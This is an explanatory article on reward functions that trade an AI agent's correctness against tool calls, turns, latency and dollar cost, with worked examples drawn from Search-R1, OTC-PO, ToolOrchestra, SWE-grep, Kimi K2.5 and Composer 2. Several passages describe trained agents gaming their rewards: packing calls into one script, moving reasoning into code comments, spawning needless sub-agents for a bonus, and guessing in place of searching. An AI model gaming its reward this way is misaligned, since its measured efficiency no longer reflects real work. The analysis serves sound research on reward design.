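# Reward functions that trade an AI agent's correctness against turns, latency and cost

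## How agents are trained by reward, and why cost enters it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, a code runner or a file editor. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest scoring rule depends only on whether the agent completed the task. Since 2025, several research groups have added a second term that lowers the score for tool calls, turns, waiting time or money spent. The two terms can conflict, because a tool call that lowers the score may also find the answer.

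### One question, three searches

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to use a search engine. The paper shows how the model handled a question asking for the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. Answering it takes two searches, first to identify the singer and then to find the singer's birthplace.

In the first turn the model writes a line of reasoning and a search query about the fragrance. A program outside the model detects the query, runs it against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and pastes the results, which include the name Britney Spears, into the transcript. In the second turn the model reads the whole transcript so far, searches for Spears's birthplace and gets back McComb, Mississippi. It could now answer, but it uses a third turn to look up where McComb, Mississippi is, and answers correctly in the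 fourth. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine settled on Beyoncé and answered Houston.

Each request to the search engine is a tool call. A turn is one round in which the model writes and the environment responds. It can include several parallel tool calls, though here each turn had at most one. The trajectory is the full record from the question to the final answer. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence of triples, each containing some reasoning, a tool call and the result. The more general definition in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes finishing among the actions the agent can take at every step, so training can shape the decision to stop as well as the wording of a query.

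Jin and colleagues describe the third search as self-verification and count it as a good sign. Wang and colleagues, looking at the same kind of agent on another question, see excessive calling. A single transcript can't show whether the search was wasted, because a check that never changes the answer looks the same as one that would catch an error one time in fifty.

### From a grade to a training update

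The correctness reward is the part of the score that records whether the agent did the task, usually as 1 or 0. The correctness check that decides this may be an answer key, a set of software tests or a judge model. Jin and colleagues used an answer key with exact matching, so for one question "McComb, Mississippi" earns 1 and "Houston" earns 0. The reward does not depend on the quality or number of the agent's search queries. The model's instructions included the line "You can search as many times as you want", although the training code capped the number of actions.

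The trajectory includes the Wikipedia passages, which the model didn't write. Training on them would push the model towards producing encyclopedia text, so Jin and colleagues left them out of the update. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 0.431 with this masking and 0.343 without it.

A raw score of 1 tells the training algorithm rather little, since on an easy question every attempt scores 1. What matters is whether an attempt did better than the model usually does on that task. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network to predict the usual score. Shao and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of trajectories for the same task and takes the group's own average as the baseline. Each trajectory then gets an advantage:

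advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries the perfume question four times, with these invented results:

| Trajectory | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | 15 | right | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 when the squared deviations are averaged over all four trajectories, as in the formula in *Dr. MAS* (2026). Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. Code that divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gets about ±0.87, with the same signs. The update then makes the text of A and B more likely and the text of C and D less likely, within a limit on how far one step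 can move the model. Real groups are often larger. Shao and colleagues, for example, sampled 64 outputs per question. Dividing by the standard deviation seems harmless here, but it causes problems when the reward includes a cost term.

GRPO in this form gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a trajectory, so it reinforces all fifteen queries in B equally, even though only two of them found the answer. Training over many groups partly corrects this, because useful queries appear more often in successful trajectories than in failed ones. But it doesn't discourage queries that neither help nor harm.

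### Why a reward for correctness permits waste

A and B get the same reward and the same advantage, so training does not favor either one. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks for general assistants. Three versions of one 27-billion-parameter model answered the same question correctly, using 15, 3 and 7 calls. The 15-call version, which had not been trained for efficiency, found the right clinical trial with its first search and fetched the page with its second call. Seven of its next nine calls repeated searches for the same trial identifier, and its last three Python runs looked for a field name in a single response.

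If those three trajectories had formed a GRPO group with only a correctness reward, each would have scored 1, so the mean would have been 1 and every advantage zero. A model that reliably solves a task therefore gets no further training signal from it, even if its solutions are needlessly long.

Rewarding only correctness gives an agent a reason to make more calls, beyond leaving it indifferent to their number. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now and a 61% chance if it searches once more. The search raises its expected reward from 0.60 to 0.61, with no penalty for the extra call. The same holds for much smaller gains, so the best policy keeps making calls as long as they help at all, up to whatever cap the system imposes. Ye and colleagues call extra exploration rational under a reward for final correctness, and *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that needless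 calls carry no penalty as long as the final answer is right.

Training runs mostly support this. Jin and colleagues saw both the number of searches and the reward rise during training, so at least some of those searches were useful. But in the experiments in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), rewarding only the final answer took the model Qwen2.5-7B from 2.2 to 6.8 turns with tool calls, and trained models exceeded even a generous estimate of how many calls a correct answer could need. Ye and colleagues had a judge model review 221 GAIA trajectories from models without efficiency training, and it classed 68% of the calls as removable.

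Tool use doesn't always rise, however. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that worked on images and was rewarded only for accuracy made about one tool call per sample throughout training. A plausible explanation is that an agent has to find useful calls by chance before training can make them more frequent, and this one rarely did. A correctness-only reward therefore doesn't always lead an agent to use tools, but it leaves wasteful calls unpenalized and encourages them wherever calls help a little.

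### What one more call costs

This matters mainly because calls are expensive. The fee for a search may well be small, but the larger expense comes afterwards, because in the usual design the model processes the entire transcript again at every turn. A search result that arrives in turn 1 is part of the input in every later turn.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives a formula for the total input over a run. If each turn adds about t tokens (word fragments, the units providers bill by), the input is t tokens at turn 1, 2t at turn 2 and n × t at turn n. The total over n turns is t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2, which grows with the square of the number of turns.

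If t is 1,500, the model read 1,500 + 3,000 + 4,500 = 9,000 tokens in trajectory A, where it made two searches and answered in its third turn. In trajectory B, it made fifteen searches and answered in its sixteenth turn, so it read 1,500 × 136 = 204,000 tokens. B used seven and a half times as many searches as A, but the model read almost 23 times as much text.

Measured figures are similar. Ye and colleagues counted tokens for a 9-billion-parameter model on GAIA before any efficiency training. It averaged 8.26 calls per question, with 13,100 tokens of tool results and 1,900 tokens of its own writing, or about 15,000 tokens of new text. It processed 104,400 input tokens, so it read each token of that text about seven times on average.

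Providers reduce the cost of rereading text through prefix caching. They store the processed form of text the model has already read and typically charge about a tenth of the list price to read it again. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, simulated this for 600 published trajectories of coding agents and found that 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache. Ignoring the discount would overstate the cost about sevenfold, or 2.4-fold if the cache worked at 75% efficiency.

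Even with the discount, cached text can cost far more than the new text a step adds. In one set of coding-agent traces described in *TokTier* (2026), the median step carried 126,180 cached tokens and 857 new ones. At a tenth of the price, the cached tokens cost as much as about 12,600 new tokens, nearly fifteen times the cost of the text the step added. Kumar and Pandey found that cost rose with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in log cost, and the average size of a tool result for only 4%. Kumar and Pandey note that this is partly arithmetic, because the cost is a sum over turns. The result is also an association, so it doesn't show that anyone could remove turns without losing correct answers.

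Other designs avoid the quadratic growth. One system in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) builds a fresh prompt at every turn, with a short record of each completed step in place of the full transcript. However, this can reduce cache reuse, because a cache only works on text that is unchanged from the start of the prompt. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that reuse can fall to 1% or lower in applications that keep rearranging their context. Unnecessary calls still add cost whether an agent resends the full transcript or rebuilds its prompt.

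### Two ways to fail, and a price between them

A designer who tries to cut calls can fail in two opposite directions. One is waste, which takes at least two forms that *SAAS* (2026) measures separately: searching when the model already knows the answer, and searching again after it has found enough. In the paper's comparison, an earlier search agent, StepSearch, searched on 99.9% of the questions it could have answered without searching.

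The opposite failure is under-investigation, where the agent answers before it has the evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that agents that never retrieved the key documents were right only 2.2% of the time. On questions like those, an agent that limits its searches is very likely to answer incorrectly.

An agent can be both wasteful and careless in a single trajectory, so a high call count doesn't rule out carelessness. Jin and colleagues report a failure in which the agent had to name the award for which the expanded version of a magazine article was a finalist. It ran nearly the same query three times, got the original article each time, never looked for the expanded version, and guessed the National Magazine Award. The answer was the Pulitzer Prize. In a GAIA trajectory that Ye and colleagues analyze,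 the agent used all 20 of its permitted calls, of which 5 advanced the task. The link to the table it needed appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it. A penalty on calls would affect both agents and might remove the repeated queries, but making fewer calls would not by itself have led either agent to the answer.

How hard should the charge press? Wang and colleagues state their aim as the least cost subject to a correct answer, which on paper never trades a right answer for a saving. Xu and colleagues give the more general form, in which training maximises the average of

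task reward − λ × cost

where the cost may be calls, delay, fees or even risk. The number λ (lambda) sets the exchange rate: how much success the reward will give up to save one unit of cost. If success is worth 1 and λ is 0.01 per call, a call is worth making only when it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. With λ at zero, the reward is back to correctness alone.

With a penalty of 0.01, trajectory A now earns 0.98 and trajectory B earns 0.85, so the shorter route to the right answer gets the higher reward, as intended. But the reward is now also higher for a wrong guess made without searching (D, 0) than for a wrong answer after three searches (C, −0.03).

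Many values of λ, the penalty per call, work for the perfume question. If a guess is right 10% of the time and two searches make success nearly certain, those searches are worth making at any λ below 0.45. A third search that adds half a percentage point is worth making only below 0.005, so any λ between those values teaches the agent to search twice and stop. But a λ that suits the perfume question can be too high for a hard research task on which 40 calls together raise the chance of success from zero to 40%. At a λ of 0.02, those calls incur a total penalty of 0.8 and add only 0.4 to the expected reward, so the best policy is to give up at once.

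## Putting a number on turns, latency and money

The exchange rate multiplies a measure of the resources an agent uses, which designers have counted in tool calls, turns, tokens, money or seconds. The choice of unit matters because it can change which of two trajectories counts as more efficient. An agent also learns to reduce whatever is penalized, sometimes in ways that don't save any resources.

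### Three searches, in sequence or at once

Suppose an agent has to find out which one of three libraries holds a manuscript. It can search each library's catalogue, and the searches take 3, 4 and 5 seconds. The model takes 2 seconds to write each turn. The initial prompt is 1,000 tokens long, and each search adds 1,500 tokens to the transcript.

If the copy is in the third catalogue, an agent that searches in sequence needs all three searches and answers in its fourth turn. An agent that sends the three searches together answers in its second turn. If the copy is in the second catalogue, the sequential agent can stop after two searches, while the parallel agent has already sent all three.

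| | Three in sequence | Three in parallel | In sequence, stopping after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Turns | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tokens read | 13,000 | 6,500 | 7,500 |
| Price, in full-price tokens | 6,250 | 5,600 | 4,350 |
| Seconds | 20 | 9 | 13 |

The price row applies the tenfold caching discount and leaves out search fees, which would add the same amount per call.

With three searches each, the sequential and parallel runs make the same number of calls and differ by only about 10% in price, but the sequential run takes more than twice as long. If the sequential agent can stop after two searches, it makes fewer calls and costs less than the parallel agent, but it still takes more turns, reads more tokens and finishes later. Some tasks require sequential searches. The agent looking for the singer's birthplace, for example, could not write its second query until the first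 had returned a name.

### What each unit leaves out

Tool calls are the easiest unit to log, and the count doesn't depend on hardware or prices. But penalizing the count treats a file lookup the same as a request to a large language model. An agent can also lower the count by packing five searches into one shell script. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes training in which the model collapsed to using only the terminal, or began leaving long chains of thought in code comments. A penalty in the reward may not have caused either habit, but one terminal command can replace several calls, and reasoning in a comment would avoid a penalty on thinking tokens.

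Turns are closer to what determines the cost, but counting them ignores how much the agent does in each one. An agent can finish in fewer turns by sending every search it can think of at once, whether or not it needs the results.

Tokens track the model's own computation. A plain total leaves out tool time and counts cached and newly written tokens the same. An agent can lower its total by handing work to another model whose tokens nobody counts. A low total can also mean that the agent guessed. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that writes search queries for shoppers, says of length penalties that a trajectory may be short because the intent was obvious or because the model picked a popular query without using the input.

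Measuring cost in money puts tokens, search fees and calls to other models on one scale, but the result depends on the price list. If the list prices a search of the user's own disk at zero, the agent can repeat that search indefinitely for free. Monetary cost also excludes latency, so two equally cheap models are scored the same even if one takes ten minutes and the other takes ten seconds.

Wall-clock time is what the user notices. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Timely Machine* because a short trajectory with slow tools can take longer than a long one with fast tools. They had models of different sizes play text adventure games under a time limit. With no tool delay, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one on the game Detective because it could take more actions in the same time. With delays of about 50 seconds per action, the 32-billion-parameter model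 did best on all four games. The better model therefore depended on tool speed, which token and call counts don't measure. Clock time, however, doesn't measure total work, so an agent can shorten the wait by running many copies of itself in parallel, which increases the cost.

One response is to penalize several units together. The length penalty for Composer 2 is computed from a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, calls and turns, so moving reasoning from thinking tokens into a tool call still adds to the sum. Somebody has to choose the weights, which are a second set of exchange rates, between one kind of usage and another. Cursor reports that the model learned to make several calls in parallel under this penalty, which makes sense because grouping calls reduces the number of turns without changing the number of calls.

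### Latency as the longest chain

Ma and colleagues calculate latency for an agent that does one thing at a time by adding the model's writing time and the tool's running time at every step. When steps overlap, that sum is too high. Latency is then the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it. In the parallel catalogue search, that chain consists of 2 seconds of writing, the 5-second search and 2 seconds for the answer. Speeding up the 3-second search would not make the answer arrive sooner.

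*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this to decide how much to penalize each step for a slow run. A step's weight is the length of the longest chain through it divided by the total latency. The three catalogue searches would get weights of 7/9, 8/9 and 1. The method aims to barely penalize steps far from the critical path, but it can't do that in a run this short. Every chain includes the same 4 seconds of writing, so even an instant search would get 4/9 of the penalty.

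A parallel group also takes as long as its slowest member, so the time saved is easy to overestimate. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that scores papers with a language model, and estimates that five papers would take 53.3 seconds in parallel and 154.8 in sequence. The estimate assumes that scoring each paper takes the average time of 25.4 seconds. The 44 scoring calls in the usage logs took between 12.7 and 58.1 seconds, so the slowest of five would usually take longer than the average, and the real saving is probably smaller.

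**SWE-grep.** *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Cognition, the company behind the coding agents Devin and Windsurf, trained only to find relevant code. Cognition's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn on this search. Searching code with an agent commonly takes 10 to 20 turns, and each turn adds a network round trip and another pass over the input. SWE-grep takes at most four turns, three to explore and one to answer, with up to eight parallel calls in each. When Cognition raised the number of searches per turn from four to eight, the model needed four turns instead of six to perform equally well. This change allowed more searches in total, so a penalty per call would have discouraged it.

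Cognition's reward had no cost term. It averaged a score for finding the right files and a score for finding the right lines. Each score combined the share of retrieved code that was relevant with the share of relevant code that the model retrieved. Because turns were limited, the model learned to make more calls per turn as training went on, without any bonus for doing so. Small models, however, quickly went to the maximum number of parallel calls and wasted many of them, for example by duplicating searches. Cognition therefore scaled the advantages by the average number of calls per turn, so that a model would first learn to use a few calls well.

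On Cognition's internal test set, SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini matched or beat leading coding models at retrieval in about a tenth of the time. Parallel tool calls explain only part of the speedup. Cognition also made the tools faster and ran both models on specialised hardware. SWE-grep ran at 650 tokens per second and SWE-grep-mini at 2,800, compared with 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

**Kimi K2.5.** The Chinese company Moonshot AI extended the idea from parallel calls to parallel agents. In its Kimi K2.5 system, a main agent can create sub-agents, each of which works through many steps of its own. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, divides a run into stages and limits what it calls critical steps:

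critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

Say the main agent takes one step to launch three sub-agents, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The run has 21 steps in total and 11 critical steps. Splitting the 10-step job between two sub-agents that take 5 steps each reduces the critical steps to 7, because the 6-step sub-agent is now the slowest. If the original run also had a pointless fourth sub-agent that took 8 steps, it would still have 11 critical steps. The measure neither rewards nor penalizes adding that sub-agent, although its 8 steps still cost money.

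Without extra rewards, the main agent tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, so the company added a bonus for creating sub-agents. The main agent could then collect the bonus by creating many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. To prevent this, Moonshot added a second bonus for finished subtasks. It gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training.

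On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the system with sub-agents scored 79.0, against 72.7 for a single agent. It also reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, sub-agents reduce critical steps by the same factor of 3 to 4.5, which translates to a saving of up to 4.5 times in clock time. The reductions in steps and time can differ, since one step can take much longer than another. Neither ratio measures cost, which matters for a system that can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls on a task.

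*Parason* (2026) studies models that split their reasoning into parallel branches. It counts tokens instead of steps along the critical path, and gives a bonus when that path is short relative to everything the model wrote. In principle, a model could earn more of that bonus by padding its shorter branches, though a cap limits the gain.

### Noise in measured time

Server load affects how many seconds a run takes, but not how many steps or tokens it uses. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) timed 834 runs of a customer-service benchmark, τ²-Bench. The median run took 116 seconds, the mean was 159 seconds, and one run in twenty took longer than 469 seconds. Much of this spread may come from the tasks, since some conversations need more turns than others. Server load and network delays, which the agent can't control, add to it.

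If two trajectories in a group make identical calls but a slow server delays one of them, a time penalty lowers that one's score. With a fixed penalty per second, random delays cancel out over enough trajectories, so they slow learning more than they misdirect it. Random delays do more harm when the reward has a sharp threshold or rescales small differences.

Ma and colleagues control some of this by assigning delays to tools in their games and multiplying the model's writing time by a coefficient that imitates faster or slower machines. Their reward treats time as an allowance. A late trajectory gets zero, and a correct one that finishes on time gets a bonus that grows with the share of the time it used:

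bonus = λ × sin(π/2 × time used ÷ time limit)

The curve flattens towards the limit. Increasing the time used from 0% to 10% of the limit adds 0.156 × λ, while increasing it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.012 × λ, so small delays just before the deadline barely change the reward. But a correct trajectory that finishes a second late loses the whole reward. An 8-billion-parameter model given supervised training on timed examples and then trained with this reward finished 53.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems within a tight limit, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3-8B.

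### ToolOrchestra: charging for dollars and seconds

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used a reward that penalized both monetary cost and time. Their agent, Orchestrator-8B, is a small model whose tools include web search, a code runner and other language models, from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model up to GPT-5. With tools this varied, the number of calls would be a poor measure of cost. Simply telling existing models to get the best results at the lowest cost didn't produce sensible choices. Qwen3-8B passed 73% of cases to GPT-5, and GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time.

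For each trajectory, the training code records how many times the agent called each tool, whether it solved the task, the cost in dollars and the elapsed time. The dollar figure converts input and output tokens at published prices. Dollars and seconds enter as negative numbers, so higher is better. The code then rescales every entry across the group of eight attempts at the same task:

scaled value = (value − group minimum) ÷ (group maximum − group minimum)

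This is min-max normalisation. The cheapest trajectory gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. If all eight have the same value, they all get 0.

A preference vector then gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted sum if the agent solved the task and zero if it failed. A quick wrong guess therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer after a long search, whereas a simple penalty per call would favor the quick guess.

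The vector lets one model serve users who want different things. In the paper's example, an employee has confidential files on a server with many graphics processors and wants to avoid outside services. The vector gives a weight of 1 to local search and two models the employee can host, and 0 to everything else, including accuracy, cost and latency. Accuracy still counts because failed trajectories get zero reward. But the tool entries reward the number of calls, so for this user, a correct trajectory that searches the local files ten times gets a higher reward than one that searches them twice. And since no weight can be negative, the vector can't directly penalize a tool the user dislikes.

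**With min-max normalisation, the value of saving a cent depends on the spread of costs within the group.** Suppose three correct trajectories on one task cost 9, 9.5 and 10 cents. Their cost scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. Three trajectories on another task that cost 10, 60 and 110 cents get the same scores. Saving one cent is therefore worth 1 point on the first task and 0.01 on the second, before the preference weight is applied. A single outlier can also change this value. If a 110-cent trajectory joined the first group, the other three would score 1, 0.995 and 0.99, leaving little incentive to choose the cheapest of them.

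Time has the same problem, and it is also noisy. If attempts at one task take between 60.0 and 60.4 seconds because of network delays, the scores still run from 0 to 1. The rule that cancels an entry applies only to exact ties, which clock times almost never produce. Su and colleagues also skip groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, but they rescale first, so a meaningless difference in time can pass that filter unless the weight on time is small. Rescaling is useful because dollars and seconds have different units and hard tasks take more of both than easy ones. A minimum range, below which the code treated the amounts as equal, would keep that benefit and remove the worst cases.

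**Changing prices and tools.** To keep the agent from memorising one set of costs, the team gave it a random subset of the tools on each training task and varied the prices, using price lists from ten providers. The team tested it on three benchmarks: the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which are at PhD level; FRAMES, whose questions each need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench. Cost and latency below are averages per task over HLE and FRAMES.

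| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B, all tools | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, all tools | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5, all tools | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5, basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |

The team trained Orchestrator-8B from Qwen3-8B, so those two rows are the fairest comparison. Training raised all three scores and cut the cost by two thirds. The number of calls fell much less, from about 12.0 to 8.2 per task across the three benchmarks. The agent saved money mainly by making cheaper calls. Its calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 to 1.6 per task, while its local searches rose from 0.8 to 1.8. A fixed penalty per call would not have rewarded this shift to cheaper calls. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost terms, though, because the same training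 also rewarded correct answers and user preferences.

The savings were less robust than the accuracy. When Su and colleagues replaced the language models among the tools with ones Orchestrator-8B had not seen in training, it still beat Qwen3-8B on HLE by 22.0 to 12.6. But it saved only 8%, at 34.8 cents per task against 37.9. They also tried a price list from a provider outside the training set, and Orchestrator-8B's scores stayed within 0.3 points at 7.5 cents per task. The other models' costs changed by less than 10%, however, so this test is weak evidence of how the agent would respond if a tool it relied on became ten times more expensive.

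### Charging only above an allowance

A charge that starts with the first call penalises necessary work along with waste. If the designer already knows one way to solve a task, the length of that solution can set a number of free calls. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, did this for tasks on simulated services such as banking, email and travel booking. Their main reward gives partial credit for each step of the known solution that the agent completes. An agent can improve its chances of matching those steps by making more calls, so the team added a penalty for excess:

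allowance B = n + (n × β, rounded up)

penalty = −α × max(0, calls − B) ÷ B

Here n is the number of calls in the known solution, and the team set both α and β to 0.5. A task with a 4-call solution has an allowance of 4 + 2 = 6, so the first six calls carry no penalty. The seventh adds a penalty of 0.5 × 1/6, or about 0.083. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so the seventh call lowers the reward by 0.0125. Completing one of four required steps adds 0.125 in partial credit. Leaving aside the other parts of the reward, a seventh call therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step.

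The allowance counts individual calls, so a solution that makes three calls in parallel earns credit for three. Longer tasks get more calls without penalty in absolute terms, but rounding up favours short tasks in proportion, since a one-call task has an allowance of two. Staying below the allowance earns no bonus. The RecGPT report explains that a limit should work in only one direction because a model that earns more by approaching an exact length can fill the remaining space with repetition.

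Abdelaziz and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the full reward, without the penalty, and with a penalty that left no slack beyond the known solution (β = 0). On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the model scored 29.0 with the full reward, 25.0 without the penalty and 22.4 with no slack. On τ²-Bench, the scores were 28.6, 28.5 and 25.5 in the same order. The penalty with no slack did worse than no penalty on both benchmarks, but slightly better than the other two on a third, T-Eval. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because generating the training data with a different model lowered the multi-turn score by 6.4 points, almost as much as the 6.6 points lost by removing the slack.

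An allowance does not penalise waste below the limit, and it can penalise a valid solution that is much longer than the known one. It also requires a known solution, which open-ended research tasks rarely have. Designers can use the agent's own successes instead. They can compare each trajectory with the correct one in its group that used the fewest resources, or they can use those successes to fix budgets before training starts, as Ye and colleagues do in CARE-PO.

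Moonshot sets each problem's token budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers, measured once at the start of training. An answer over budget gets zero reward, but only if the model's average accuracy on that problem has reached a threshold. Training alternates between phases with and without the budget, because Moonshot had found that models trained under rigid budgets could not make good use of extra tokens on hard problems. The method reduced the number of tokens its earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking wrote by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance.

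## Joining correctness and cost in one reward

A count of calls or dollars affects training only once the designer combines it with the correctness reward. The simplest method subtracts a penalty for the count from the correctness reward. Other methods multiply the correctness reward by an efficiency factor, or use gating, which applies the penalty only to trajectories that pass the correctness check. The choice of method determines whether an agent benefits from giving up early, and how much accuracy it will sacrifice to use fewer calls or dollars.

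### Subtraction and the break-even rule

With subtraction, the reward for a trajectory is

reward = correct − λ × calls

Suppose the agent has made n calls and would be right with probability p if it answered now. One more call would raise that probability to p′. Its expected reward is p − λn if it stops, and p′ − λ(n + 1) if it makes the call and then answers. The call pays when

p′ − p > λ

The n earlier calls don't affect whether the agent should make another, because their penalty applies either way. The agent's current confidence isn't enough to decide either. At λ = 0.01, an agent that is 95% sure should make a call that would bring it to 99%, while an agent that is 30% sure should stop if the next call would give it no new information.

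Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove a version of this rule for tools with different prices: add a tool if the gain in success per unit of cost is at least λ. They study which tools to give an agent before it starts, but their payoff has the same form. They also show that ranking tools by usefulness fails when prices differ. Suppose one tool adds 0.30 to the chance of success at a cost of 3, another adds 0.20 at a cost of 1, and having both adds 0.50. The gains per unit of cost are 0.10 and 0.20, so at λ = 0.15 only the second tool is worth adding, even though it is less useful.

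The rule evaluates only the next call, so it can stop the agent too early. In the perfume question, suppose the chance of a right answer stays at 10% after the first search, which finds only the singer's name, and reaches 99% after the second. At λ = 0.1, the first search fails the test because it adds a penalty of 0.1 and no gain. The two searches together gain 0.89 for a penalty of 0.2. Feng and colleagues therefore train their stopping rule to compare stopping now with the best continuation of any length. Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories makes the same comparison, provided the agent sometimes tries both searches.

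Applying the rule also requires a rough estimate of p. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that the best strategy for exploration in general depends on the model's probability of success and the cost of each action. Its method gives the agent an estimate of its uncertainty, based on the model's own confidence or on a trained predictor. An agent that can't tell easy questions from hard ones can only learn the number of searches that earns the highest average reward.

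Subtraction can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. At λ = 0.1, a right answer after 12 calls scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a wrong answer after no calls scores 0. In general, a right answer beats an immediate wrong one only if it took fewer than 1/λ calls. If a call really costs a tenth of what a success is worth, this ranking is correct, because 12 calls cost more than the success is worth. But if the designer picked λ only to discourage waste, the reward trains the agent to give up on any task that needs more than ten calls.

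Cursor's answer for Composer 2 was to make each extra unit cheaper than the one before. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the penalty as

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

where x is the weighted sum of tokens, calls and turns, and k and q control the curve. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 at x = 3 and 18 at x = 99. A straight line with the same starting slope would reach 99. The next unit costs 1 at the start of the run and 0.1 by x = 99. Cursor reasons that an extra step matters more on a task that takes a few calls than on one that takes hundreds.

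Cursor's curve is the reverse of the allowance that Abdelaziz and colleagues use, which penalizes only the calls after the first few. The curve puts the most pressure on short tasks and keeps the penalty manageable on long ones. It also gives an agent little reason to stop once it has followed a wrong approach for a hundred steps.

### Multiplying by an efficiency factor

Wang and colleagues multiply instead. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), uses

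reward = α × tool factor × correctness reward

with α set to 1 in the main experiments. A wrong answer has a correctness reward of 0, so it earns 0 however few calls it took. For training with GRPO, let m be the number of calls in the trajectory and n the fewest calls in any correct trajectory on the same question. Then

f = 2nm ÷ (m + n)

tool factor = sin(π × f ÷ 2n)

Substituting the first line into the second gives sin(π × m ÷ (m + n)), so the factor depends only on the ratio of m to n. If the minimum is 2 calls, a correct trajectory earns 1 with 2 calls, about 0.87 with 4, and about 0.59 with 8. The two correct trajectories on the perfume question, which used 2 and 15 searches, would earn 1 and 0.36.

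When n is 0 the formula would divide by zero, so OTC-PO switches to

tool factor = cos(π × m ÷ (2m + c))

where c is the maximum number of turns or calls. With c = 4, a correct trajectory earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. Abdelaziz and colleagues are stricter where the right behaviour is to call nothing: the agent gets 1 for making no calls and 0 for making any. The PPO version of OTC-PO uses the cosine for every question, because PPO as Wang and colleagues run it has no group of trajectories to compare. That version therefore charges for necessary calls along with wasteful ones.

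**Estimating the fewest calls needed.** The minimum number of calls a question needs is unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the agent's own correct attempts. They lower this estimate, n, whenever a later attempt succeeds with fewer calls, and found that training was more stable this way than when recomputing the minimum for each group of attempts. The estimate adapts to the question and the model. If a question takes six searches, a correct answer earns the full reward with six, and if a model can already answer without any calls, its minimum is zero.

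A lucky guess can make this reward favour guessing over searching, though. A model might guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time and always get it right after two searches. One correct guess sets n to 0, and n can't rise again. From then on, with c = 4, guessing earns 0.75 on average and searching earns 0.71.

**Why not add the two terms?** Wang and colleagues tried adding the tool factor to the correctness reward and found the result "unstable and sub-optimal". The model raised its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. An example with the cosine factor and c = 4 shows how that can happen. On a hard question, say an immediate guess is right 5% of the time, and four calls raise that to 40%:

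| | Guess at once | Four calls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Tool factor | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.20 |

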